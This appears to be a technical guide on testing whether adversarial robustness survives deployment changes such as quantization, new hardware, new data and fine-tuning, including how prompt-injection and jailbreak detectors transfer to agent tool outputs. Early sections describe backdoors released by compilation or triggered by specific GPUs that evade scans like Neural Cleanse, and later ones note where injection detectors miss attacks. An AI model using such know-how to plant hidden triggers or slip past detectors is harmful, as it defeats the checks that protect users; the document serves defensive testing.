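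The backdoor can also target one GPU and stay inactive on all the others, which worked in 64–99% of attempts. The success rate fell as the attacker chose more images, and the attack became ineffective beyond four. The backdoor is especially hard to find because the image contains no trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on many images, so it would not find this backdoor even on the right GPU. A tester would have to guess which image the attacker had picked.

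### Countermeasures and where to scan

Both groups tested ways to disable the backdoors without finding them first.

| Countermeasure | Backdoor | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Released by a compiler | 24.4%, 18.4% and 4.8% on three models (chance: 10%, 10% and 1%) |
| One step of fine-tuning | Triggered by hardware | 0–6% |
| Mixed-precision arithmetic | Triggered by hardware | 10–25% |
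| A different batch size | Triggered by hardware | From near 0% to near 100% |
| Small random noise on the input | Triggered by hardware | Falls quickly once the noise is large enough |

Very little noise is needed to stop hardware-triggered backdoors. The backdoors survived changes of up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps the number format can represent. For a value near 1, that is roughly 0.0001, far less than one level of an 8-bit image. Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning because it was the most reliable option. Chen and colleagues found that it removed most of the effect of their own attack but was still inadequate.

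None of these tests included an attacker who expected the countermeasure. Song and colleagues say Q-Misalign is meant to make the harmful behaviour survive fine-tuning, so attackers have already begun to adapt. Fine-tuning on clean images can also weaken an adversarially trained model, so the tester has to repeat the adversarial tests afterwards.

Because of these attacks, the converted file should be scanned on the target device, since only that scan can reveal behaviour that conversion has released. Converting the model in-house is not enough, because all three attacks work when honest users convert the model with unmodified tools. Scanning the original checkpoint is still worthwhile because it finds ordinary backdoors using exact gradients and little compute.

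The final version is harder to scan because compiled code usually provides no gradients. For a quantized model, the tester can search for triggers on a matching simulation and try the candidates on the device. This will not work for a backdoor that depends on a compiler's exact rounding, because the simulation rounds differently. Scans that need only outputs, such as STRIP, can run on the device itself, although STRIP can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. For a language model, the tester should repeat the full set of harmful and harmless requests on the quantized version and read the answers for unexpected content such as advertisements.

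A scan that finds nothing also needs a control. The tester can plant a known, harmless backdoor in a similar model, convert it the same way and check that the scan finds it on the device. Such a control would have shown whether the INT8 version of Neural Cleanse was working. The tester can also scan clean models converted the same way to measure the false-alarm rate. If the scan misses the planted backdoor, a negative result on the deployed model is not evidence that the model is clean, and the tester has to rely on where the weights came from.

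## Moving a defence to other data

A defence can lose robustness when its inputs differ from those used to develop it, even if the weights, number format and hardware stay the same. For example, a hospital might buy an adversarially trained classifier that finds tumours in tissue images. The hospital's microscope and stains may differ from those used for the training images, its researchers may fine-tune the model for a new task such as grading tumours, or an attacker may distort the images in a way that the training didn't cover.

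The right comparison depends on what has changed. If the inputs are new but the task is the same, the tester can attack the model on both datasets and measure an ordinary transfer gap. If the model is fine-tuned for a new task, the published figure is a poor reference, because 45% robust accuracy means something different with ten classes than with two. A new kind of attack changes the threat model, so the tester should report the result separately from the transfer gap.

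### Restating the perturbation budget

A budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels in an 8-bit image. A 16-bit image has 65,535 steps between black and white, so the same fraction allows a change of 8/255 × 65,535 = 2,056 levels. But many 16-bit files hold data from 12-bit sensors, which use only 4,096 levels. A change of 2,056 levels is about half that range, and no defence could reasonably be expected to withstand it. Scaled to the 12-bit range, the budget is about 128 levels.

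Many models receive standardized inputs, z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean of the data and σ the standard deviation. To convert a budget on z into raw units, the tester multiplies it by σ:

ε_raw = ε_z · σ

Rehman and Shafique attacked their brain-signal decoders with a budget of 0.005 on the standardized signal. For a channel with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, that is 0.1 microvolts. If recordings from a new headset have a standard deviation of 40 microvolts and the developer standardizes them with that value, the same budget of 0.005 lets the attacker change the signal by up to 0.2 microvolts, twice as much as before.

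The effect of an ℓ2 budget also depends on the size of the input. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over n values changes each one by 0.5/√n, which is about 2.3/255 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.33/255 for a 224 × 224 one.

A perturbation budget in the correct units can still be unsuitable for the new data. Croce and colleagues use thresholds that researchers chose so that the true labels of images from the original distribution should not change. A perturbation that leaves a truck recognizable could erase a faint lesion in a medical scan. Someone who knows the new domain should therefore look at perturbed examples to confirm that their true labels have not changed.

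### Natural accuracy is not robustness to an attacker

Researchers use "robustness" to mean both accuracy on naturally different images, such as foggy ones, and accuracy on those images when someone attacks them. *Generalist++* (2025) mixes the two by describing accuracy on images with corruptions such as noise and blur as resistance to "OOD attacks" (out-of-distribution attacks), although nobody had attacked the images.

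A model can do very well on one measure and fail completely on the other. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two leading methods for handling corrupted images, CARD-Deck and PLAT, alongside ordinary adversarial training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Method | Original images | Shifted images | Original, attacked | Shifted, attacked |
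|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

A buyer who looked only at the second column would choose CARD-Deck, which has almost no resistance to an attacker.

Adversarial training can raise or lower natural accuracy under distribution shift, depending on the shift. Croce and colleagues found that it often helped on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which differ from the originals by pixel-level changes. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on most of the shifted datasets they tried. Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that robustness to artificial changes rarely carried over to naturally different photographs.

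Taori and colleagues' results on video show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. They scored each model on the worst of several nearly identical frames. On one dataset, adversarially trained models did 6.7 percentage points better on average than their accuracy on single frames predicted. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, because their accuracy was much lower to begin with.

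*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for audio. Because the effect varies this much, a tester needs to measure both clean and robust accuracy on the new data.

### Robust accuracy in an unseen domain

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on several domains and attacked them on another that was left out of training. For instance, they held out one style for testing from PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. They also trained a tumour detector on tissue images from four hospitals and tested it on images from a fifth.

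All the models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Training mixed clean images with adversarial images made by five steps of PGD, and the test used AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. This is a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the results are not comparable with figures at that budget. The last two columns, calculated from the reported averages, give the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack.

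| Dataset | Clean accuracy, source → unseen (%) | Robust accuracy, source → unseen (%) | Survived, source (%) | Survived, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 → 75.3 | 76.0 → 56.7 | 82 | 75 |
| OfficeHome (objects) | 72.0 → 52.2 | 52.3 → 34.0 | 73 | 65 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 79.7 → 69.2 | 58.8 → 47.1 | 74 | 68 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | 71.6 → 27.5 | 52.9 → 4.0 | 74 | 14 |
| Tissue images | 95.3 → 91.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 87 | 67 |

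Robust accuracy fell by about 19 points on PACS and 22 on the tissue images. On PACS, most of the loss came from mistakes that the model made on an unfamiliar style even without an attack. On the tissue images, which came from an unseen hospital, clean accuracy fell by only 4 points. Most of the loss in robust accuracy there came from images that the model classified correctly until they were attacked, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have missed it.

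Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalizes to unseen domains. This fits PACS, where the undefended model had 0.3% robust accuracy in the unseen style, but not TerraIncognita, where robust accuracy was only 4.0% even with adversarial training. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the model's predictions on clean and perturbed images. It gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training on every source and every unseen domain, including the unseen hospital, where it reached 67.6%. More robustness on the original data therefore seems to improve robustness on new data, although two training methods are too few to establish how reliable the pattern is.

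The same study tested randomized smoothing, whose certificates remain valid on new data because each covers one input, regardless of its source. But a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, and the model may label noisy copies of an unfamiliar image less consistently. On PACS, the average certified radius fell by only about 6% in the unseen style. Alhamoud and colleagues report that the loss of certified accuracy at the unseen hospital was four times as large.

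Visual similarity did not predict these losses. The researchers measured how much the domains differed using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Photographs differed most from the other PACS styles, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. For small shifts in an image's position, the average certified radius was even larger on photographs than on the training styles.

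Pretraining may explain this exception. ImageNet consists of photographs, so a pretrained network had already seen many photographs even when the researchers held out the ones in PACS. Four styles are too few to rule out a weaker relationship, but the experiment does show that testers still need to run the attack when the new images look similar to the old ones.

A change in the mix of classes can also alter robust accuracy, even if the images within each class stay the same. Croce and colleagues found large differences in robust accuracy between classes, with deer especially vulnerable in CIFAR-10. Suppose a model has 60% robust accuracy on one class and 20% on another. If the two classes are equally common, overall robust accuracy is 40%, but if the weaker class makes up 80% of the deployed data, it is 28%. Reporting robust accuracy for each class separates this effect from a real change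 in robustness.

### Predicting robustness from the original dataset

*OODRobustBench* examines whether a tester can predict a model's robustness on new data from its published robustness figure. Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 187 of them from RobustBench and other published work. They tested each model on four naturally different versions of its dataset and on 15 types of corruption at five severities. This required 80 adversarial evaluations per model, so they replaced AutoAttack with MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster and gave similar results in their checks.

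On shifted data, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 27 for ImageNet. Some shifts caused much larger drops on CIFAR-10: 30 points for fog, 32 for altered contrast and 38 for CIFAR10-R, a version with different image styles.

Part of the loss in fog may come from keeping the attack budget fixed. If fog shrinks every brightness difference to 40% of its original size, a change of 8/255 is as large relative to those differences as a change of 20/255 was before. An attacker who edits the digital file gains this advantage, but one who paints a pattern on an object does not, because the fog fades the pattern too.

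Li and colleagues also report that more robust models lose more robustness under shift, which they describe as diminishing returns. This is true in percentage points. Averaged over shifted data and unfamiliar attacks, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, and the weakest of the 20 methods in their main comparison fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. However, both lost about the same share of their original robustness (43% and 42%).

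Across models, robust accuracy on the original data was a good predictor of robust accuracy on most shifted datasets, with a straight line usually explaining over 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). Croce and colleagues had already found a positive correlation on shifted versions of CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues point out that they tested only three shifts and 39 models with similar architectures. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not predict robust accuracy on shifted data.

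The prediction is least reliable for the changes in data where a buyer is most likely to need it. Correlations were weaker for noise, fog, altered contrast and some natural shifts, and weaker still when Li and colleagues left out the poorer models. One published method, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average model. Its rank fell from 22nd on the original data to 57th after the change of data and attacks.

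To use the trend, a tester would attack several public robust models on both datasets and fit a line. Suppose the line is

shifted robustness = 0.6 × original robustness − 2

A model with 60% robust accuracy on the original data should then have about 34% on the new data. This prediction can help a tester choose between models, but it is more useful when the new data has no labels, because with labels the tester can attack the chosen model directly. In the two shifts that Li and colleagues tried, the rate at which two robust models agreed on attacked images also followed a linear trend, with R² of 0.99 and 0.95.

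They also extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original data. The lines put its robust accuracy at only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These limits are rough, since the best real CIFAR-10 model was nearly 30 points short of perfect, but they suggest that better results on the standard benchmark alone will not be enough.

Testing at only one severity of data shift can also mislead. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model's advantage under one degree of shift may disappear when the shift is only slightly stronger. A camera test should therefore include light, moderate and heavy fog.

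### Attacks and images that training did not cover

*OODRobustBench* also tests models with attacks they were not trained on. Robustness to an ℓ∞ attack predicted reasonably well how robust models were to larger budgets, ℓ2 attacks and an attack that changes colours. But it hardly predicted robustness to StAdv, which bends the image slightly, or to LPA, which limits the change by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. On CIFAR-10, R² was close to zero for both attacks.

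The PGD-trained model in the earlier table had 49.4% accuracy under the standard attack. It averaged 45.5% under the unfamiliar ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and 19.1% under the four other kinds of attack. Another model, trained against visually subtle changes, had 55.0% accuracy under those four attacks but only 29.4% under the standard one. Two of the four resembled its training attack, so its advantage on wholly unfamiliar attacks is probably smaller. The better choice of model depends on what an attacker can do to the image.

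An attacker who can submit any file can also start with an unrelated picture and alter it until the model assigns it to a chosen class. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested this on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Attacks that started from unrelated pictures succeeded up to four times as often as those that started from CIFAR-10 images. On undefended models, both kinds of attack succeeded almost equally often.

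Some systems try to reject unfamiliar images by requiring high confidence, which may work less well on a defended model. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training usually made classifiers worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, textures and other unfamiliar pictures. If an attacker can submit arbitrary inputs, the test should include attacks that start from unrelated images, and it should attack the rejection rule and the classifier together.

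### Fine-tuning a robust model for a new task

Developers often adapt a pretrained model by replacing its last layer and training on new examples. Whether robustness survives depends partly on which layers they change. Let g(x) be the features that the earlier layers extract, and let wᵢ be the last layer's weights for class i. The lead of class i over class j is

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · g(x)

ignoring constant terms. If no allowed perturbation moves the features by more than D, it can change this lead by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · D. With D = 0.5 and a weight difference of length 2, any image whose correct class leads by more than 1.0 is safe.

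Training only the last layer leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so any protection from a small D can carry over. But D may be larger on images from the new domain, and the new classes may be hard to separate using the old features. Training earlier layers on clean images can increase D and so reduce robustness, because nothing in the loss keeps D small. Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned compressed robust models on clean images and found that robustness fell significantly.

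The number of layers that can be retrained without losing robustness varies by model. A developer can train only the last layer, attack the result, then unfreeze one block at a time, training and attacking again at each stage. If accuracy on the new task is still too low when robustness starts to fall, the developer can switch to adversarial fine-tuning. Batch normalization needs attention even in frozen layers, because many frameworks keep updating its stored averages during training, which changes the features even though the weights stay fixed.

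Robust pretraining can also improve clean accuracy. Alhamoud and colleagues cite Salman and colleagues (2020), who found that adversarially pretrained models were more accurate than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on new tasks. Alhamoud and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning and found that PGD training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen PACS styles from 80.2% to 75.3%. They attribute the difference between the two results to fine-tuning, which lets a model learn from the target data. Neither result shows that the fine-tuned model resists attack. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) accordingly defines resistance to PGD and accuracy on changed backgrounds or styles as separate properties.

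To find out what robust pretraining contributed, the tester needs two controls on the new task: a model with ordinary pretraining and the same fine-tuning, and a model trained adversarially on the new task. If the robustly pretrained model does no better under attack than the ordinary one, its robustness has not transferred. If it does nearly as well as the adversarially trained one, robust pretraining has saved the work of adversarial training on the new task.

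### Quantized models on shifted data

Quantization and new data often occur together, and their combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits without retraining. Three versions of DeiT, a vision transformer, lost between 0.48 and 0.91 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The small version, DeiT-s, lost 4.02 points on PACS sketches when sketches were the unseen style, and 5.62 points on ImageNet images with severely altered contrast.

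For DeiT-s, the contrast change alone lowered accuracy from 79.85% to 39.46%, and quantization alone lowered it by 0.91 points. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 38.55%, but it was 33.84%. A likely reason is that unfamiliar images have smaller margins, which leave less room for rounding errors.

These figures are for the worst cases that Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues selected, so the average loss under shift is probably smaller. The researchers measured only natural accuracy, with no attacker. The margin argument suggests that an attacked model could lose more, but these results don't show how much more. A different dataset can also help, as when 4-bit rounding badly damaged Pandey and Ye's CIFAR-10 model but barely affected their traffic-sign model.

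The ResNet-50 results, including a loss of only 0.04 points on sketches, provide almost no evidence about quantization because the converter evidently left nearly all of the model's weights unchanged. The model's file stayed at 90.03 MB after "4-bit" conversion, while the DeiT-s file shrank from 82.71 to 25.64 MB.

*Recti-Q* also proposes a repair that freezes the quantized network and trains a small correction to the last layer, using only data from the original domains. This recovered 1.17 of the 4.02 points lost on sketches and 2.68 of the 5.62 lost on images with altered contrast. On noisy images, however, the correction raised the accuracy of the lightly quantized ResNet-50 from 19.68% to 27.04%, although quantization had lowered it by only 0.15 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra training rather than from repairing rounding errors. Applying the correction to the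 full-precision models would separate the two effects. For an adversarially trained model, the tester also has to repeat the attacks after the correction.

### Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors in new applications

Language-model detectors often fail on new data, both by missing attacks and by blocking harmless text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 prompt-injection detectors for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars. Each detector reads a tool's output before the agent does. If it flags a harmless output, the agent may be unable to finish the user's task.

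Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model, so that the outputs were certain to be harmless. He then inserted injections into the tools' data, replayed the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains injections in emails, tables and answers about code. The last three columns give the share of each benchmark's injections that each detector caught when its threshold allowed 1% false positives on that benchmark.

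| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold (%) | AgentDojo, caught (%) | τ-bench, caught (%) | BIPIA, caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. At its default threshold, it would have blocked 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, because one false alarm among several tool outputs is enough to stop a task. It gave the highest possible injection score to a message confirming a password change. The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo.

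Liu traces the difference to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the ones absent from its training set, so training on the attack text did not help. Horizon-Labs's detector, which was trained on inputs that resembled an agent's, did best on both agent benchmarks.

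In Liu's study, quantization mattered much less than a change of data. Liu also used a general language model as a judge. Its 4-bit and 16-bit versions separated harmful from harmless AgentDojo outputs almost equally well, but moving from AgentDojo to BIPIA reduced the share of injections the judge caught from 57.4% to 14.9%.

*BELLS-O* (2026) reports a much better result for PIGuard, which caught 92.1% of prompt injections with 0.3% false positives. This need not contradict Liu, since PIGuard also did very well on one of his three benchmarks. In the same evaluation, each dedicated jailbreak detector flagged over 25% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and one, Lakera Guard, flagged 81.9%. The detectors were apparently responding to the style of the requests rather than to any harm in them.

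Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data helps only if they resemble the application's prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors with such examples and nearly eliminated false alarms on similar test prompts they had prepared, but many remained on harmless security-related prompts from public sources. One detector had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, above 0.98 but flagged about a third of those public prompts. No threshold gave any of their own detectors both an F1 of 0.95 and a false-positive rate below 10% on those public prompts.

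Topic also affected missed attacks and false alarms separately. One detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code, but nearly all of them elsewhere. In legal text, another caught as many attacks as before but flagged 25.2% of the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim chose their public prompts to provoke false alarms, so these rates are not estimates for everyday traffic.

A defence also needs to be tested on both attacks and harmless prompts in each new language. Shire and Kim tested only single English messages. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) includes jailbreaks translated into Zulu among its 12 types of attack. A high detection rate on these doesn't show that a detector works unless it is also tested on harmless Zulu prompts, because a detector that flagged all Zulu text would catch every attack. *Beyond AUROC* also found that one public set of attacks repeated a single harmful request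 with different suffixes. A detector might have learned to recognize that request instead of the attack, so the researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. If one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, Horizon-Labs's detector, which catches 82.2% of AgentDojo injections at that rate, would raise about 120 false alarms for every correct one. Thresholds also do not carry over reliably between datasets. At its default setting, a ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs he used to test the detector, which makes the test slightly easier than if he had set the threshold in advance.

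A developer should therefore choose the threshold on harmless traffic from the application and check it on a separate sample. If a detector flags none of 300 independent harmless outputs, the developer can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Developers should treat detection rates more cautiously because Liu and Shire and Kim used only fixed attacks. An attacker who adapts prompts to the detector, as Nasr and colleagues did, will probably succeed more often than the fixed attacks in these benchmarks.

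## Designing the test and reporting it

When a model moves into a product, its number format, preprocessing, device and data often all change at once. Testing only the reference and deployed configurations measures the transfer gap but does not show which change caused it, so the developer won't know what to repair.

### Choosing configurations

Four changes give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and running a full set of attacks on each may take too long. A shorter plan makes each change separately to the reference configuration, then undoes each change separately in the deployed one. Including the unmodified reference and deployed configurations, that makes ten tests. If quantizing the reference model lowers robust accuracy by 2 points and undoing quantization in the deployed system recovers about 2 points, quantization acts mostly independently of the other changes. If undoing it recovers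 much more, part of the loss comes from quantization combined with other changes.

A tester who has time for only three or four tests can split the changes into two groups. One test might use the quantized model and the new preprocessing with the original device and data. If most of the loss appears there, the next test can change only quantization or only preprocessing. These tests are useful even when the overall gap is small, because new data may lower measured robust accuracy by 9 points while gradient masking in the quantized model raises it by 8, leaving a gap of only 1 point.

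Some combinations cannot run, such as a full-precision model on a microcontroller with too little memory. The tester can simulate them but should label the results as simulated. A comparison that seems to change one thing may change several. For example, a new serving framework can also use a different number format.

### Combined effects

Suppose a factory quantizes an adversarially trained classifier and uses it to sort parts into ten types. A tester measures the classifier's robust accuracy before and after quantization, on both the published images and the factory's own. The figures in this example are invented.

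| Robust accuracy (%) | Published images | Factory images |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50 | 41 |
| INT8 | 48 | 35 |

Quantization alone costs 2 points and new data alone costs 9. If the two losses simply added up, the deployed system would have 39% robust accuracy. It has 35%, so 4 points come from the combination:

combined effect = 35 − 48 − 41 + 50 = −4

A tester could instead assume that each change removes a fixed share of the remaining robustness. The predicted robustness is then 50 × 0.96 × 0.82 = 39.4%, so combining the changes still removes about 4 points more than predicted. With larger losses, the two assumptions can give quite different predictions, so the tester should state which one they used.

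The combination also affects what the developer should do. Quantization causes a 2-point drop on the published images and a 6-point drop on the factory images, and only the second drop matters to the factory. Returning to full precision would recover those 6 points. Adapting the INT8 model to the factory's images could recover up to 13, but would need new data and more training.

### Sample size and paired comparisons

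With n independent inputs and a measured accuracy p, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. With 1,000 inputs and an accuracy near 50%, that is 3.1 percentage points. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 9,600 inputs. The interval covers only the luck of which inputs the tester drew. It does not allow for adversarial inputs that the attack failed to find.

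A comparison between two precisions can be much more precise if the tester attacks the same inputs in both. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 published images survive attack at full precision but not at INT8, and 20 survive only at INT8. Robust accuracy falls by 2 points. McNemar's test, the same paired comparison as for the Qwen3-4B refusals, sets the losses b against the gains c:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 = 2.58

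A fall of 2.58 standard errors is fairly strong evidence of a real loss. If the tester had kept only the totals and treated them as independent samples, the same fall would be 0.89 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. When only a few outcomes change, an exact binomial test is more reliable than this formula.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise. Suppose the factory images show 90 losses and 30 gains after quantization. The 4-point combined effect is then 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.3 if the tester had used a different random sample for each of the four tests. The tester cannot use pairing to measure the effect of the new data, because the published and factory images are different pictures.

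These formulas assume independent inputs, but neighbouring video frames or paraphrases of one harmful request are not independent. If a tester takes 20 frames from each of 50 videos, and the correlation between outcomes within a video is 0.3, the 1,000 frames carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. The interval grows from 3.1 points to about 8. Sampling more videos is better than sampling more frames from each.

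Rehman and Shafique followed this principle with their brain-signal decoders. They averaged each person's results over the three random seeds and then compared the versions across the nine people, instead of counting every recording as separate evidence. In all nine people, the pruned models' gradients matched the full-precision gradients less well than the INT8 models' gradients did. With nine pairs, the smallest p-value their two-sided test can give is 2/2⁹, or about 0.004. They reported 0.016 after a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

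Correcting for multiple comparisons matters when a tester searches many configurations for a loss of robustness. If quantization changed nothing, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But a correction makes real losses easier to miss. The tester should decide in advance that the comparison between the reference and deployed systems is the main one, leave it uncorrected, and correct the exploratory ones.

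Rare failures take more trials to detect. Even with no failures in 300 independent trials, the failure rate could be about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. This limit applies only to the kind of trial sampled, so a test on 300 old jailbreak prompts gives no upper limit on the success rate of new ones.

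### Giving each configuration a fair attack

Running the same attack for the same number of steps may be unfair, because an attack can make slower progress on a quantized model. The next table, also invented, shows robust accuracy on the published images.

| Attack steps | Full precision (%) | INT8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 61 |
| 100 | 51 | 55 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 50 | 48 |
| 800 | 50 | 48 |

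A tester who stopped at 50 steps would report that quantization had raised robust accuracy by 8 points. At 200 steps, quantization would seem to make no difference. The tester can use the same stopping rule for both models instead of a fixed number of steps, such as doubling the steps until a doubling lowers accuracy by less than half a point. An attack can also level off because it is stuck, so the tester still needs to run the other kinds of attack and try every successful input on both models.

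Wang and colleagues searched for medical images that only the deployed system gets wrong, and the effort this took differed between inference engines. On two GPUs, successful searches against Qwen2.5-VL took an average of 23 steps on vLLM and 156 on TensorRT-LLM. A limit of 100 steps would probably have removed many of the TensorRT-LLM successes and few of the vLLM ones, making TensorRT-LLM look more consistent than it was.

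Tuning can favour the reference model too. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already overfit to two widely available families of defended models, because researchers test new attacks on them so often. The tester should therefore tune the step size, loss and score scaling separately for each configuration, using the same computing time for each.

On a deterministic classifier, trying more attacks cannot unfairly lower robust accuracy, since each success is a real adversarial input. But on a noisy chip or a language model that samples its answers, enough repetitions will eventually produce a failure, so the tester should fix the number of attempts per input and rerun the successes to estimate how often they work. When people write the attacks, half of the people should start with the quantized model and half with the original, because they learn as they go. They should not know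 which version they are attacking.

### Setting a pass threshold

The tester and the system's owner should agree on two limits before seeing any results: a minimum robust accuracy for the deployed system and a maximum transfer gap. If they limit only the gap, a model that falls from 12% to 11% could pass with almost no robustness. A model that falls from 70% to 45% would clear a 40% minimum, even though such a large drop suggests that something went wrong during conversion.

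A rule such as "pass unless the loss is statistically significant" rewards small tests. With only 100 images, four losses and two gains also make a 2-point fall, but it is 0.8 standard errors, so the model would pass. The true loss could be as large as 6 points. A better rule requires the upper confidence limit on the loss to be below the maximum. For paired results, the standard error of the loss is

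SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 40 losses and 20 gains in 1,000 images, the net loss is 2 points and its standard error is 0.77 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 0.77, or about 3.3 points. If the maximum allowed loss is 3 points, the test has not shown that the model passes. With 2,000 images and the same rates of loss and gain, the upper limit would be 2.9 points and the model would pass.

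The minimum for a pass should depend on how much harm an error can do, how many attempts an attacker gets and which other safeguards remain. A pass also counts only if the same attacks succeed against the undefended control.

### Screening in simulation

A developer may have a dozen candidate models with different bit widths, calibration sets and high-precision layers, and attacking each one on the device would be slow. The tester can first run a short gradient attack on 200 inputs in simulation and discard the candidates that clearly fail. Longer attacks on more inputs then reduce the list to one or two for native testing. Passing the screening is not enough to approve a candidate, because a short attack may have missed adversarial inputs.

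Rehman and Shafique used the device only to check the simulation. For ShallowConvNet, about 5% of predictions differed between the two, but most of these differences cancelled out, so accuracy under attack was only 0.54 points higher on the device.

The disagreement rate is a safer guide than the difference in accuracy when deciding which candidates need native tests. On the same inputs, the simulation's accuracy and the device's cannot differ by more than the share of predictions on which they disagree. If the minimum acceptable accuracy is 40% and the simulation gives 43%, then with a 5% disagreement rate the device's accuracy on those inputs could be as low as 38%. Fresh attacks on the device could lower it further.

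### Changes that require a new test

A result applies to the configuration the tester recorded. These changes should lead to at least a partial retest.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Quantization method, bit width or calibration data | Fresh attacks on the new file, using an updated simulation |
| New weights or fine-tuning | All tests |
| Driver, compiler or runtime | Comparison on stored inputs, then fresh attacks if outputs differ materially |
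| Device, number of GPUs or batch size | The same comparison under the new conditions |
| Camera, supplier, language or group of users | A new sample of inputs, with fresh attacks |
| Filter version or blocking threshold | Attacks on the whole system, and the false-alarm test |
| A stronger published attack | Attacks on both the reference and deployed configurations |

For the stored comparison, the tester can keep several hundred clean inputs and the strongest perturbed version of each, including those that did not fool the model. If every output is bit-identical after a driver update, the earlier result probably still holds. If the scores change by more than the smallest margins among the perturbed inputs, the tester should attack the model again. This shortcut is suitable only for weights from a trusted source, because compiling a model can activate a hidden backdoor that may not affect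 any of the stored inputs.

For a remote endpoint, the tester should also repeat the identity test on a schedule.

### The report and its wording

The report should let another tester repeat the work and show a buyer which system the result covers. This template uses the invented factory example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The deployed classifier has at least 40% robust accuracy and a transfer gap of at most 5 points |
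| Configurations | Full records for all four tests, with file hashes |
| Threat model | Attacker knows the model and changes each value of the resized image by up to 8/255 |
| Inputs | 1,000 published images and 1,000 factory images, each factory image from a different production batch |
| Attacks | Direct gradient, carried-over and score-based; accuracy levelled off at 400 steps |
| Native execution | All successful inputs rerun on the device, plus a score-based search on 200 survivors |
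| Control | Undefended model has 0% robust accuracy in all four tests |
| Deployed result | 35% (95% interval 32–38%) |
| Transfer gap | 15 points (10.7–19.3) |
| Effect of quantization on factory images | 6 points (3.9–8.1); 90 losses and 30 gains |
| Verdict | Fail; limits fixed before testing |
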